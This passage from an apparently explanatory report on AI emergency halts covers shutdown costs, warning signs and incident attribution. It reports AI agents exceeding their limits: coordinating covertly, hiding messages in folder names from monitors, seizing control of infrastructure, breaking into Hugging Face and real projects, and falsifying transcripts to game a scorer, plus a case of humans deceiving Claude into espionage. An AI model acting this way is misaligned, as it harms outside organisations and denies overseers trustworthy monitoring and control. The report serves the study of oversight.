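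NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* lets anyone produce such an estimate online. It uses West's method for most of the world and, for sub-Saharan Africa, a separate model that accounts for informal economies. NetBlocks describes the results as "rough estimates", and Kreitem's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns* recommends comparing them later with actual losses.

None of these calculations separates the effect of a shutdown from the effect of the unrest that often prompts it. The Internet Society (2025) tries to do this by predicting shutdowns from elections and earlier shutdowns, then relating the predicted shutdowns to economic results. Its worked example estimates that a ten-day shutdown in India would lose $83 million. West's formula, applied to the same GDP figure, would give nearly $40 billion. The example uses an assumed coefficient, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of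 almost 500-fold is a reason to distrust any single estimate of the cost of halting AI, whose contribution to the economy is harder to measure than the internet's.

### What happened when software stopped

The best-studied interruption of an AI service is Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which the country's data protection authority imposed on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted about four weeks later. Economists used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare programmers in Italy with those in neighbouring countries.

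*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that output among more than 8,000 users fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days, then recovered. That figure is still cited, but it is weaker than it sounds because it covers only software releases, which are rare. The chance that a user published one on a given day fell by about 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4 percent. The effect appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their output showed no significant change.

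The same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, replaced the paper a year later. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) covered over 36,000 users and found no significant effect on overall output in the first four working days without ChatGPT. Users resolved fewer reported problems, but less experienced programmers produced more, perhaps because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down.

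*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Among 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal, losing ChatGPT reduced a combined measure of coding activity by 6.4 percent. The study also found that novices gained the most productivity from having the tool, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result. Four days is a short time to observe software development, so I would put more weight on the longer study for a halt that lasts weeks. However, the evidence for the first few days is consistent with no overall loss.

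Italy's 2023 ban is also a poor guide to the present. When the Census Bureau first asked American firms about AI that September, 3.7 percent used it, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026). The Bureau has since broadened its question, but even the old wording gave about 10 percent by late 2025. The ban also left people ways to keep using AI. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in Italy on the first working day of the ban, and programmers could still use GitHub's own AI assistant. A VPN would not restore access to a model that the operator had switched off at the server.

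The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 shows what a sudden loss of widely used software can cost, though it did not involve AI. The security company sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, and technicians had to repair each machine by hand. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. About a quarter of them were disrupted. The loss equals roughly 11 percent of one day's revenue for the whole group.

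The damage varied widely by industry. Claims Journal (2024) reports that average losses ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines, and that health care and banking bore 57 percent of the total while earning only 20 percent of the revenue. An estimate of the cost of halting AI could therefore be badly wrong if it applies one average loss to every industry.

Parametrix sells insurance against such outages, and it modeled its figure rather than adding up company accounts. The figure leaves out losses that spread beyond the 500 companies. Parametrix expected insured losses of $0.54 to $1.08 billion, while Fortune (2024) cites estimates from two other firms of $300 million to $1 billion and $400 million to $1.5 billion. Parametrix also warns insurers against using the outage as their main guide to cloud failures, because some industries, such as hospitals, are less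 exposed to those. An AI halt would usually be more like a cloud failure than like this outage, because the computers themselves would still work.

Direct evidence on recent AI interruptions is limited. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) notes that most studies examine people who still have access to language models. It reports on knowledge workers who kept diaries during four days without these models and were then interviewed. This method can show where people have come to rely on AI, but it doesn't measure how much output is lost.

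### Whether each further day costs more or less

West's formula assigns the same cost to every day of a shutdown. Morocco's block on internet calls lasted 182 days in that dataset, and the last day counts as much as the first, even though Moroccans had half a year by then to find other ways to call.

The cost per day of a halt can fall as people switch to another company's model, return to older software or drop the least useful tasks. But it can also rise. Staff can work overtime for a few days, but not for a month. A factory can use up its spare parts, and a software team can put off maintenance until something breaks. The manufacturing study that Deloitte describes found that a ten-day internet outage would do more damage towards its end. Adaptation seems likely to outweigh these growing losses when one company's models go offline and rivals remain available. If all AI services stop, people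 have far fewer alternatives, and a long halt becomes more dangerous.

### A rough range for the United States

The table sets out assumptions for a halt that affects a single large provider, as the June 2026 order did, and for one that affects every AI model in the country. Several numbers are guesses, and the table labels them as such.

| Assumption | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US output per day | $85 billion | $85 billion | Rounded, from $31 trillion a year |
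| Share produced by firms that use AI | 32% | 69% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*; Yotzov and colleagues |
| Output those firms lose on the first day | 0.5% | 6.4% | Guess; Bonabi and colleagues |
| Extra loss in other industries | None | 66% | Guess; study in Deloitte |
| Recovery | Half the loss made up later | 10% added | Guesses |
| Thirty-day loss, as a multiple of the first day's | 10 | 45 | Guesses: people adapt; daily loss doubles by the end |
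| One provider's share of the loss, one day | 5% | 30% | Guesses about market share and switching |
| One provider's share of the loss, thirty days | 1% | 10% | The same, with more time to switch |

The high estimate for a one-day halt of all AI is $85 billion × 0.69 × 0.064 × 1.66 × 1.1, or about $6.9 billion. The other results use the same method.

| Scope of the halt | One day | Thirty days |
|---|---|---|
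| One large provider | $3 million to $2 billion | $7 million to $31 billion |
| All AI models | $70 million to $7 billion | $700 million to $310 billion |

The high estimate for one day, 8 percent of daily output, looks pessimistic beside Deloitte's older example, which put the loss of the entire internet at 1.9 percent. But the actual loss could be higher than the estimate, because the 6.4 percent comes from programmers in 2023, many of whom probably didn't use ChatGPT. If firms that now run whole processes through AI agents lost 20 percent of their output, the one-day figure would exceed $21 billion.

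The low and high estimates for a one-day halt of all AI differ by a factor of about 100. A single assumption, how much output firms lose on the first day, accounts for a factor of nearly 13, so a reliable figure for it would narrow the range to about eightfold. Companies could measure this loss by switching off AI tools for randomly chosen teams and comparing their work with that of other teams.

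### Delayed care and other human costs

GDP is a poor measure of harm to patients. The closest evidence on that harm comes from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand payment. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, linked a database of these attacks to claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Attacked hospitals treated 17 to 24 percent fewer patients in the first week. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose by 34 to 38 percent.

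Smaller disruptions can be hard to detect in national figures. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found no significant change in activity across hospital trusts as a whole when the ransomware struck Britain's National Health Service in 2017, but about 6 percent fewer admissions at infected hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. At least 239 of the affected services directly involved patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. The study detected failed services remotely, over the internet, so it can't show whether any patient was harmed.

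*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies and found two groups of patients at much greater risk than others. One is people with emergencies such as strokes and cardiac arrests, for whom minutes matter. The other includes cancer and diabetes patients, who depend on digital equipment for treatment and can deteriorate quickly without it.

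An AI halt would normally leave medical records, laboratories and monitors working, so it should do much less harm than ransomware. Suppose that 2,000 people die in US hospitals on an ordinary day, that 27.6 percent of them are in hospitals that use AI, and that losing AI is between 1 and 10 percent as harmful as a ransomware attack. A one-day halt would then cause about 2 to 20 extra deaths. The last assumption is a guess, and the estimate depends almost entirely on it. Exempting hospitals would prevent many of these deaths, but only if the AI provider can identify their requests.

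Other harms are harder to count. A halt takes AI tools away from people who defend computer networks, while attackers can keep running open-weight models on their own machines. It may also cause harm that doesn't change GDP. For example, a blind person who uses a model to read medicine labels may lose some independence or take the wrong pill.

### Putting deaths in the same account

Government agencies often put a dollar value on deaths using the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, 2 to 20 deaths would add $20 million to $200 million to the cost of a one-day halt. The added amount could more than double the low estimate for halting all AI, but would hardly affect the high one.

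In *Priceless* (2004), Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling object to putting a dollar value on lives, arguing that lives are not commodities. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson also argues that what people pay as consumers doesn't capture how they value life. A practical problem is that richer people can pay more to avoid the same risk. Defenders reply that any decision about safety spending implies some value for a life, and that stating the value at least opens the choice to criticism.

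An official can partly avoid the dispute by using the threshold formula to compare deaths with deaths. A halt that would cause 20 deaths, and prevent 10,000 if the danger is real, saves lives on average when the danger is more than 0.2 percent likely to be real. A second calculation can compare money with money. The official needs to put a monetary value on lives only if the two calculations lead to different decisions.

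### Growing dependence and the threshold

Suppose a halt of all AI would avert $1 trillion in harm if the danger were real. Under the estimates above, a one-day halt would be financially worthwhile if the probability of danger exceeded a threshold that lies between 0.007 and 0.7 percent. For a thirty-day halt, the threshold lies between 0.07 and 31 percent. The same warning may therefore justify a one-day halt but fall far short of justifying a thirty-day one.

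These thresholds rise as people depend more on AI. Kent Applied reports that the share of US businesses using AI, as measured by the Census Bureau's current question, grew from 17.3 to 24.6 percent in the eleven months to October 2026. If the cost of a halt grew in proportion, the thresholds would have risen by about 42 percent, even with no change in the danger. More capable and more widely used systems may also be able to do more damage, which would lower the thresholds. Companies can limit the increase by keeping older software working and having staff practise using it.

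## Warning signs and the rule that turns an alert into a pause

The threshold formula uses p, the probability that the danger is real, which an operator usually has to estimate from indirect signs. The table lists six kinds of sign, roughly in order of how early they appear.

| Warning sign | A competing innocent explanation | How early it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability in a test | The model saw the answers in training, or the test is easier than the real task | Often before release |
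| Stated intention to do harm | Role play, or a prompt that invited it | Before the act, if anybody reads it |
| Concealment from monitors | A logging fault, or a harmless workaround | Before or during the harm |
| Unauthorised access or copying | Wrong network settings, or a routine backup | Sometimes days before the worst harm |
| Interference with a shutdown instruction | Software that restarts stopped programs automatically | Only once somebody tries to stop the system |
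| Harm already done | A human attacker, or an ordinary fault | Too late for the first victims |

The earliest signs are generally the easiest to explain away. Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act, so a program that monitors this text may find a plan before the model carries it out. But a model may write similar sentences when a user has asked it for a thriller. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. That much warning would have been useful, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident, when it already knew what to look for.

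Concealment can be hard to distinguish from a workaround. In the weeks before the intrusion, agents in OpenAI's research environment left notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. After staff restricted what agents could do there, some began putting messages in folder names. This looks like concealment, but folder names may simply have been the easiest place left to write.

Unauthorised access can also have an innocent cause, though it seems like stronger evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models may have had no hostile aim, but the organisations still needed protection, so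 an innocent explanation doesn't always make an alert false. Early signs also help only if someone is looking for them. One of the four cases dates from January 2026, and Anthropic found it at least six months later.

Interference with a shutdown instruction is the most direct sign of loss of control, but it can't appear until somebody tries to stop the system. An operator can check for it before an emergency by rehearsing shutdowns. A failed rehearsal would still need investigation, because many servers run software that restarts any program that stops unexpectedly, which could look like interference by the AI.

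### Could do harm, or is doing it

A dangerous capability found in a test shows that a system could do harm, while a break-in or an attempt to block a shutdown is evidence that it may be doing harm now. Stated intentions fall somewhere between the two.

An emergency halt makes more sense against a model's conduct, which it can interrupt, than against its capabilities, which remain when the halt ends. Capabilities call for lasting measures, such as stronger safeguards or a decision not to release the model. A halt may also make sense when a new finding reveals what people could do with a model already on sale, which was the concern behind the June order.

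A model's capabilities still matter in an emergency because they affect how much harm might follow an alert. If a model that can discover new software flaws starts probing a company's network, the operator has more reason to hurry than if a weak model does the same.

A model can also affect the real world during a test of its capabilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an evaluation in which Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, which was their normal practice at the time, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

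### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised to take particular precautions. Zhang and colleagues call the documents containing these promises frontier safety policies, and compare them to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes. They place thresholds in the first two phases of China's emergency system, prevention and early warning, which come before response and recovery.

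A Chinese framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI uses yellow and red lines. When a model approaches a yellow line, the developer adds protection and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line, for example by making harmful biological agents easier to acquire, can lead to limits on further development or release. The EU's code of practice asks companies to define tiers of risk by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. Companies must also estimate when a model might pass the highest tier, so that authorities can prepare.

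Barnett and colleagues give thresholds a larger role in a coordinated halt. For instance, developers might have to stop development if a model could replicate itself without human help. Barnett and colleagues think defining such thresholds for real use would take significant effort, whereas limits on the computing power used for training face no technical hurdle. Computing power is easier to measure, but it is only an indirect guide to what a model can do.

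A threshold can trigger a pause only if testers can tell when a model has crossed it, and that is getting harder. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged, partly from the trend in earlier models, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart.

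Reviewers may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, even with extensive access to a company's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If crossing it had automatically required a halt, METR and Anthropic might have disagreed about whether to halt even though they agreed about the risk.

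Crossing a threshold must also have consequences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the third version of its safety policy abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value when the tests are this crude, but outsiders can no longer treat the threshold as a promise to halt.

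### How little outsiders can rule out

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and are getting harder to monitor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common, and models' hidden capabilities stronger, than the company believes. The report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as low, up from a previous rating of "very low".

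METR reviewed that judgement in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

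The review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. A deeper investigation might have been more or less reassuring. Their reason for accepting the low rating will weaken as models improve, and four months earlier METR had been unable to find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities with its own tasks.

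METR had more access the following month, which helped but didn't settle the matter. Anthropic supplied extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the sensitive evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. To avoid helping rival developers, Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other experts can't fully check METR's reasoning.

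The absence of alerts is also weak reassurance, because monitors can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to catch chemical and biological misuse. If a government had required proof of safety during those months, the lack of alerts would have looked like stronger evidence than it was.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

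Under OpenAI's August 2026 rule, an alert should lead to a pause if the evidence stays inconclusive. The company's monitors search the models' reasoning and actions for signs such as deception, sabotage, data theft and attempts to get around security. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting one. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

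The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so a deadlock leads to a pause. An alert alone is enough to stop the experiment, but the word "conclusively" sets a high standard of proof for continuing it. The deadline is just as important because without it, the experiment would keep running during a slow investigation.

Suppose "conclusively" means 99 percent certainty that the alert is false. Staff would then pause whenever the chance of real danger exceeded 1 percent. That threshold makes sense if a pause would prevent at least 100 times as much harm as it costs when the danger is real. If pausing an experiment cost $50,000 in idle chips and lost time, it would have to prevent at least $5 million in harm if the danger were real. A break-in at another company could plausibly do that much damage.

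The rule also suits a single experiment because a needless pause mostly harms OpenAI itself, and the company can often resume the work the next day. Its staff know the task they set and can read complete logs, so they have a fair chance of resolving an alert in half an hour.

The rule would be too slow for some dangers, because notification and investigation together can take an hour. If an immediate pause could avert 60 percent of the harm, and that share halved every ten minutes, a pause after an hour would avert less than 1 percent.

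An alert from before the Hugging Face intrusion shows a different weakness. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported that something was probing machines across OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking test, which were using the software store as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Eight days later, after the store crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it.

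The 30-minute rule might not have changed the June decision. The alert was accurate, because the probing had happened, but the responders could explain it as an ordinary part of a hacking test. The rule would have required a pause if a "false" alert means that the reported activity never took place, but the responders could have let the test run if it means that the activity has a known and acceptable cause. OpenAI is now drawing up severity levels that cover attempts to cross security boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Those levels would help more than a shorter deadline, provided they apply even when staff think they know why the agents are acting that way.

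A pause also needs criteria for ending it. OpenAI took the compromised store offline on 5 July, blocked the flaws it had found, and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet the next day and later used a different flaw to get around the network controls. The company says it will clarify who can approve a restart, but the 30-minute rule includes no requirements for what they would need to know.

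### The same rule with a billion users

A wrong pause costs far more for a service with a billion users. By rough estimates, taking one large provider offline for a day would cost between $3 million and $2 billion. At the same 1 percent threshold, the halt would have to avert between $300 million and $200 billion in harm if the danger were real. Some dangers are that large, but most misuse by a single customer would cause less harm.

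The number of alerts would also grow with the number of users. If a service had a billion users who each had one conversation a day, a monitor that raised one unresolvable false alert per billion conversations would stop the service about once a day. A laboratory that used the same monitor on a million test runs a year would see such an alert about once in a thousand years.

Anthropic had to filter records on a comparable scale when it searched for more incidents like its four break-ins. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents, but no others as serious. The first scan was deliberately broad, so its flags were not equivalent to severe alerts, but a company that paused its service whenever such a filter flagged something would be paused almost all the time.

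Responders would also find it harder to clear each alert. They know why their own colleagues are running a hacking test, but a customer who asks a model to probe a network might be a criminal or a security consultant testing a client's defences. Half an hour may not be enough to find out which, and privacy rules may limit what staff can read.

The rule could still work for a large service if "the relevant activity" meant one conversation or account. Pausing an account for an hour does little harm, so it is reasonable to make the customer accept a pause while an alert is unresolved. Before withdrawing the whole model, the company should need positive evidence that the danger extends beyond that account, such as the same unexplained behaviour in many unrelated accounts or signs that someone had copied the weights. But if a wider danger could do most of its harm within minutes, waiting for that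 evidence may mean acting too late.

Automation makes the choice of scope more important. OpenAI is building tools that would end an experiment if paged staff don't respond quickly. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that the company eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems. An unanswered page in a laboratory would waste a night's work, but the same default applied to an entire public service could cut off a billion people.

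## Telling an autonomous AI from a human operator or an ordinary bug

An alert may show that an AI agent is probing a stranger's network without showing why. Somebody may have told it to, the agent may have strayed from its task, or a wrong setting may have connected a harmless exercise to the real internet. Attribution means finding out which of these happened, and the remedy depends on the answer. If a criminal is directing the agent, the provider can block the account and the police can look for its owner. If the cause is a fault, engineers can repair it. If the agent acted on its own, other copies of the same model may do the same in similar conditions, so halting the model everywhere makes most sense in this case.

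In an example with invented numbers, investigators put the chance of a human operator at 50 percent, a fault at 40 percent and an AI acting on its own at 10 percent, with equal harm in each case. Blocking the suspect's account averts 80 percent of the harm if the suspect is behind it, and none otherwise. Halting the model averts 60 percent if the AI is acting on its own and none if the cause is a fault. If a person is directing the model, halting it averts only 30 percent, because that person can switch to another model. Overall, the block averts 40 percent of the expected harm and the halt averts 21 percent. If new evidence raises the chance of an autonomous AI to 90 percent and lowers the other two to 5 percent each, the halt averts about 56 percent and the block only 4 percent.

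### The Hugging Face intrusion, signal by signal

In July 2026, Hugging Face's staff investigated an intrusion for days before learning that OpenAI's models were behind it. The table draws on OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Signal | What people concluded or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in OpenAI's training runs left one another notes in a shared software store, and on 26 May some reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed, but the leaders who later handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
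| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported probing inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 4–5 July | The store crashed, and responders found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of it | They took the store offline, fixed the flaws they had found and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No new alert | Hacking tests resumed |
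| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face cut them off; OpenAI did not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | It blamed an attacker using autonomous agents, could not identify the model, and had told the police |
| 17 July | OpenAI read the disclosure | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of accounts linked to the store | Responders began stopping the tests, with no reason yet to connect them to Hugging Face |
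| 20 July | Credentials in OpenAI's files matched ones that Hugging Face had already revoked | The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident |

Most of these explanations were partly true. The probing in June came from a test that people had ordered. The store had software flaws in July, and Hugging Face was right that autonomous agents had attacked it. Its only mistake was to suppose that somebody had sent them. It suggested that the agents came from either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model without any, but they came from a developer's own test.

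Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained to OpenAI that it had let tests continue after the alerts of both 27 June and 5 July. The company did interrupt the tests for two days in July. OpenAI concedes some of the criticism. Its technical report states that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, states that they "should have".

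Hindsight makes the June decision look worse than it may have seemed at the time, and outsiders can't judge it fully without knowing how many similar alerts had proved harmless. But pausing one test run would have done little harm, so even a modest chance that the agents had strayed from their task justified it. The staff had found out where the activity came from but had not yet asked whether anyone had meant the agents to do it.

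OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests before attribution, about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day. Completing the halt took much longer. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models mainly responsible, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and inference with the main model. On 29 July it shut down one more version that it had missed. A government that ordered a model shut down everywhere would depend on the same kind of search for versions still running.

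### What each kind of evidence can prove

Account and compute logs record which account gave an instruction and which machines carried it out. They are the best evidence of whose system was involved, but usually only the operator has them. Hugging Face could reconstruct what an intruder did from its own log of more than 17,000 events. It could tell that software was carrying out the intrusion because thousands of actions came from many short-lived computing environments, but it couldn't tell who, if anyone, had given the instructions.

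Credentials can link two investigations, as they did on 20 July. A match shows that the same stolen keys appear in both, but it doesn't prove that the same intruder used them. Some of the keys the agents used came from public web pages, where other intruders could also have found them. The link became much stronger when Hugging Face reported that its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that the agents had used.

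Vectra AI, a security company, argues that the case was solved only because OpenAI came forward, since there was little of the usual evidence of an attacker's identity. That is largely right, although Hugging Face might eventually have traced the intrusion itself from the server name.

Timing can show that software is at work, since people don't perform thousands of actions over a weekend. It can also help tie an intrusion to a particular source. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents in OpenAI's tests stopped at the same time, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. Outside investigators could not establish why the agents stopped. The drop in activity would be expected if the tests were driving the attack, but it may also have happened because the agents had failed to find what they were looking for.

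An intruder's choice of targets gives clues to its motive. Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief science officer, said the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets and ignored anything a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. This makes an ordinary thief less likely but doesn't rule out a spy, who might want the same datasets.

Model transcripts record an agent's actions and often its written reasoning, so they are the most direct evidence of why it acted. They are central to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint inquiry with the AI safety group Redwood Research. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board and about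 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Agents wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway.

The transcripts also changed the account of the motive. OpenAI (2026) had announced on 21 July that the models broke in to obtain solutions to their test. METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the message board. At Hugging Face they mainly looked for information about the automated scorer, which they expected to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. OpenAI still calls the search for solutions a primary driver, but accepts that many agents carried on because of the scorer.

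Transcripts can be false, however. Some agents learned to make the record show one command while the computer ran another. METR and Redwood found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those they examined. Every instance they noticed was a small trial, and the reasoning they saw was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. They could not rule out more skilful falsification that they had missed.

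OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two findings are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI means that its logs accurately recorded whatever the altered tools returned. Either way, investigators should check transcripts against records the agent can't reach, such as network traffic logged on a separate machine.

The inquiry had other limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered, which excluded both the training incidents in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The researchers had to rely on AI models to read most of the material, and they said these models were often unreliable. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, cites other researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents calling themselves OpenAI's. Such a signature is weak evidence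 on its own because anybody can write it. A later section covers deliberate fakes. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. The wording would help outsiders judge how far people had invited the behaviour.

The closest investigators can get to an experiment is a replay, in which they run the same situation again with one thing changed and see whether the behaviour changes. METR and Redwood couldn't do this with the main research model because OpenAI had locked it away, even from its own researchers. A halt can therefore postpone the test that would best explain the incident. OpenAI kept the weights, so replays are still possible later.

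Replays show what sets off a behaviour but not how the model acquired it. The Decoder reports that METR therefore wants investigators to be able to search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests removing parts of the data to see how the resulting model behaves.

### The model or its containment

Everyone agreed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without human direction, but people still disagreed about what had gone wrong. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity veteran quoted by Tom's Hardware, called it a control failure because a properly contained model could not have done these things. Willison found the result of the July test at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) "entirely unsurprising" because its agents had internet access without the usual safeguards. Forkast reports that Anthropic described its own break-ins during tests as closer to an operational failure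 than an alignment failure.

OpenAI blames both the models and its own lack of safeguards. It lists four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It also admits it left out safeguards that it uses in its public products. The test contributed too. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

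The evidence supports the view that weak containment and the model both contributed. Weak containment can't be the whole cause, because agents in the same environment behaved differently. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the message board took part in the attack, but some agents wrote that it was unethical and refused to join. The model can't be the whole cause either, because its tendency to compromise infrastructure fell when OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models. The largest drop was by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI ran this experiment itself and has an interest in the result.

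Anyone deciding what to halt needs to know which other systems share the cause. A flaw in containment endangers every test in the same environment, whatever model is running. On 19 July, for example, agents from a different research model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the software store. A harmful tendency in a model stays with its weights wherever they are used. OpenAI acted on both possibilities by closing the test environment and locking away the research model. It reported no effect on the availability of its products, even though GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sold to the public, had played a smaller part in the attack. Leaving the public version running was reasonable if the experiment with ChatGPT's safeguards is sound.

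### A spying campaign, a government test and a run of outages

Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a case in which people directed the AI. A group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but people chose the targets and made a handful of important decisions in each operation. They also falsely told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm.

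To a victim, this campaign might have looked much like the Hugging Face intrusion, because an AI performed most of the actions in both cases. The share of work done by AI is therefore weak evidence of who is responsible. The two cases differed in who picked the targets, and Anthropic could see that in its customers' accounts. It banned the accounts, warned the victims and told the authorities, but kept Claude available to everyone else. Some outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for them to check its conclusions.

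AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case in which it was easy to identify the system responsible but not to explain its behaviour. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real software project. AISI stopped all related tests within an hour of the alert. It later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The behaviour had begun three days before the alert.

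No outsider was directing these agents, but they could have misbehaved for several reasons. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. That ordinary bug does not explain every case, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not tell how far the agents had treated the real people they deceived as characters in an exercise.

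In replays of the incident, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often, AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. This is evidence against the idea that the agent attacked only because it mistook a person for part of the simulation, but it doesn't quite rule that out, because a model may not believe what a prompt tells it. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour might not carry over to real use.

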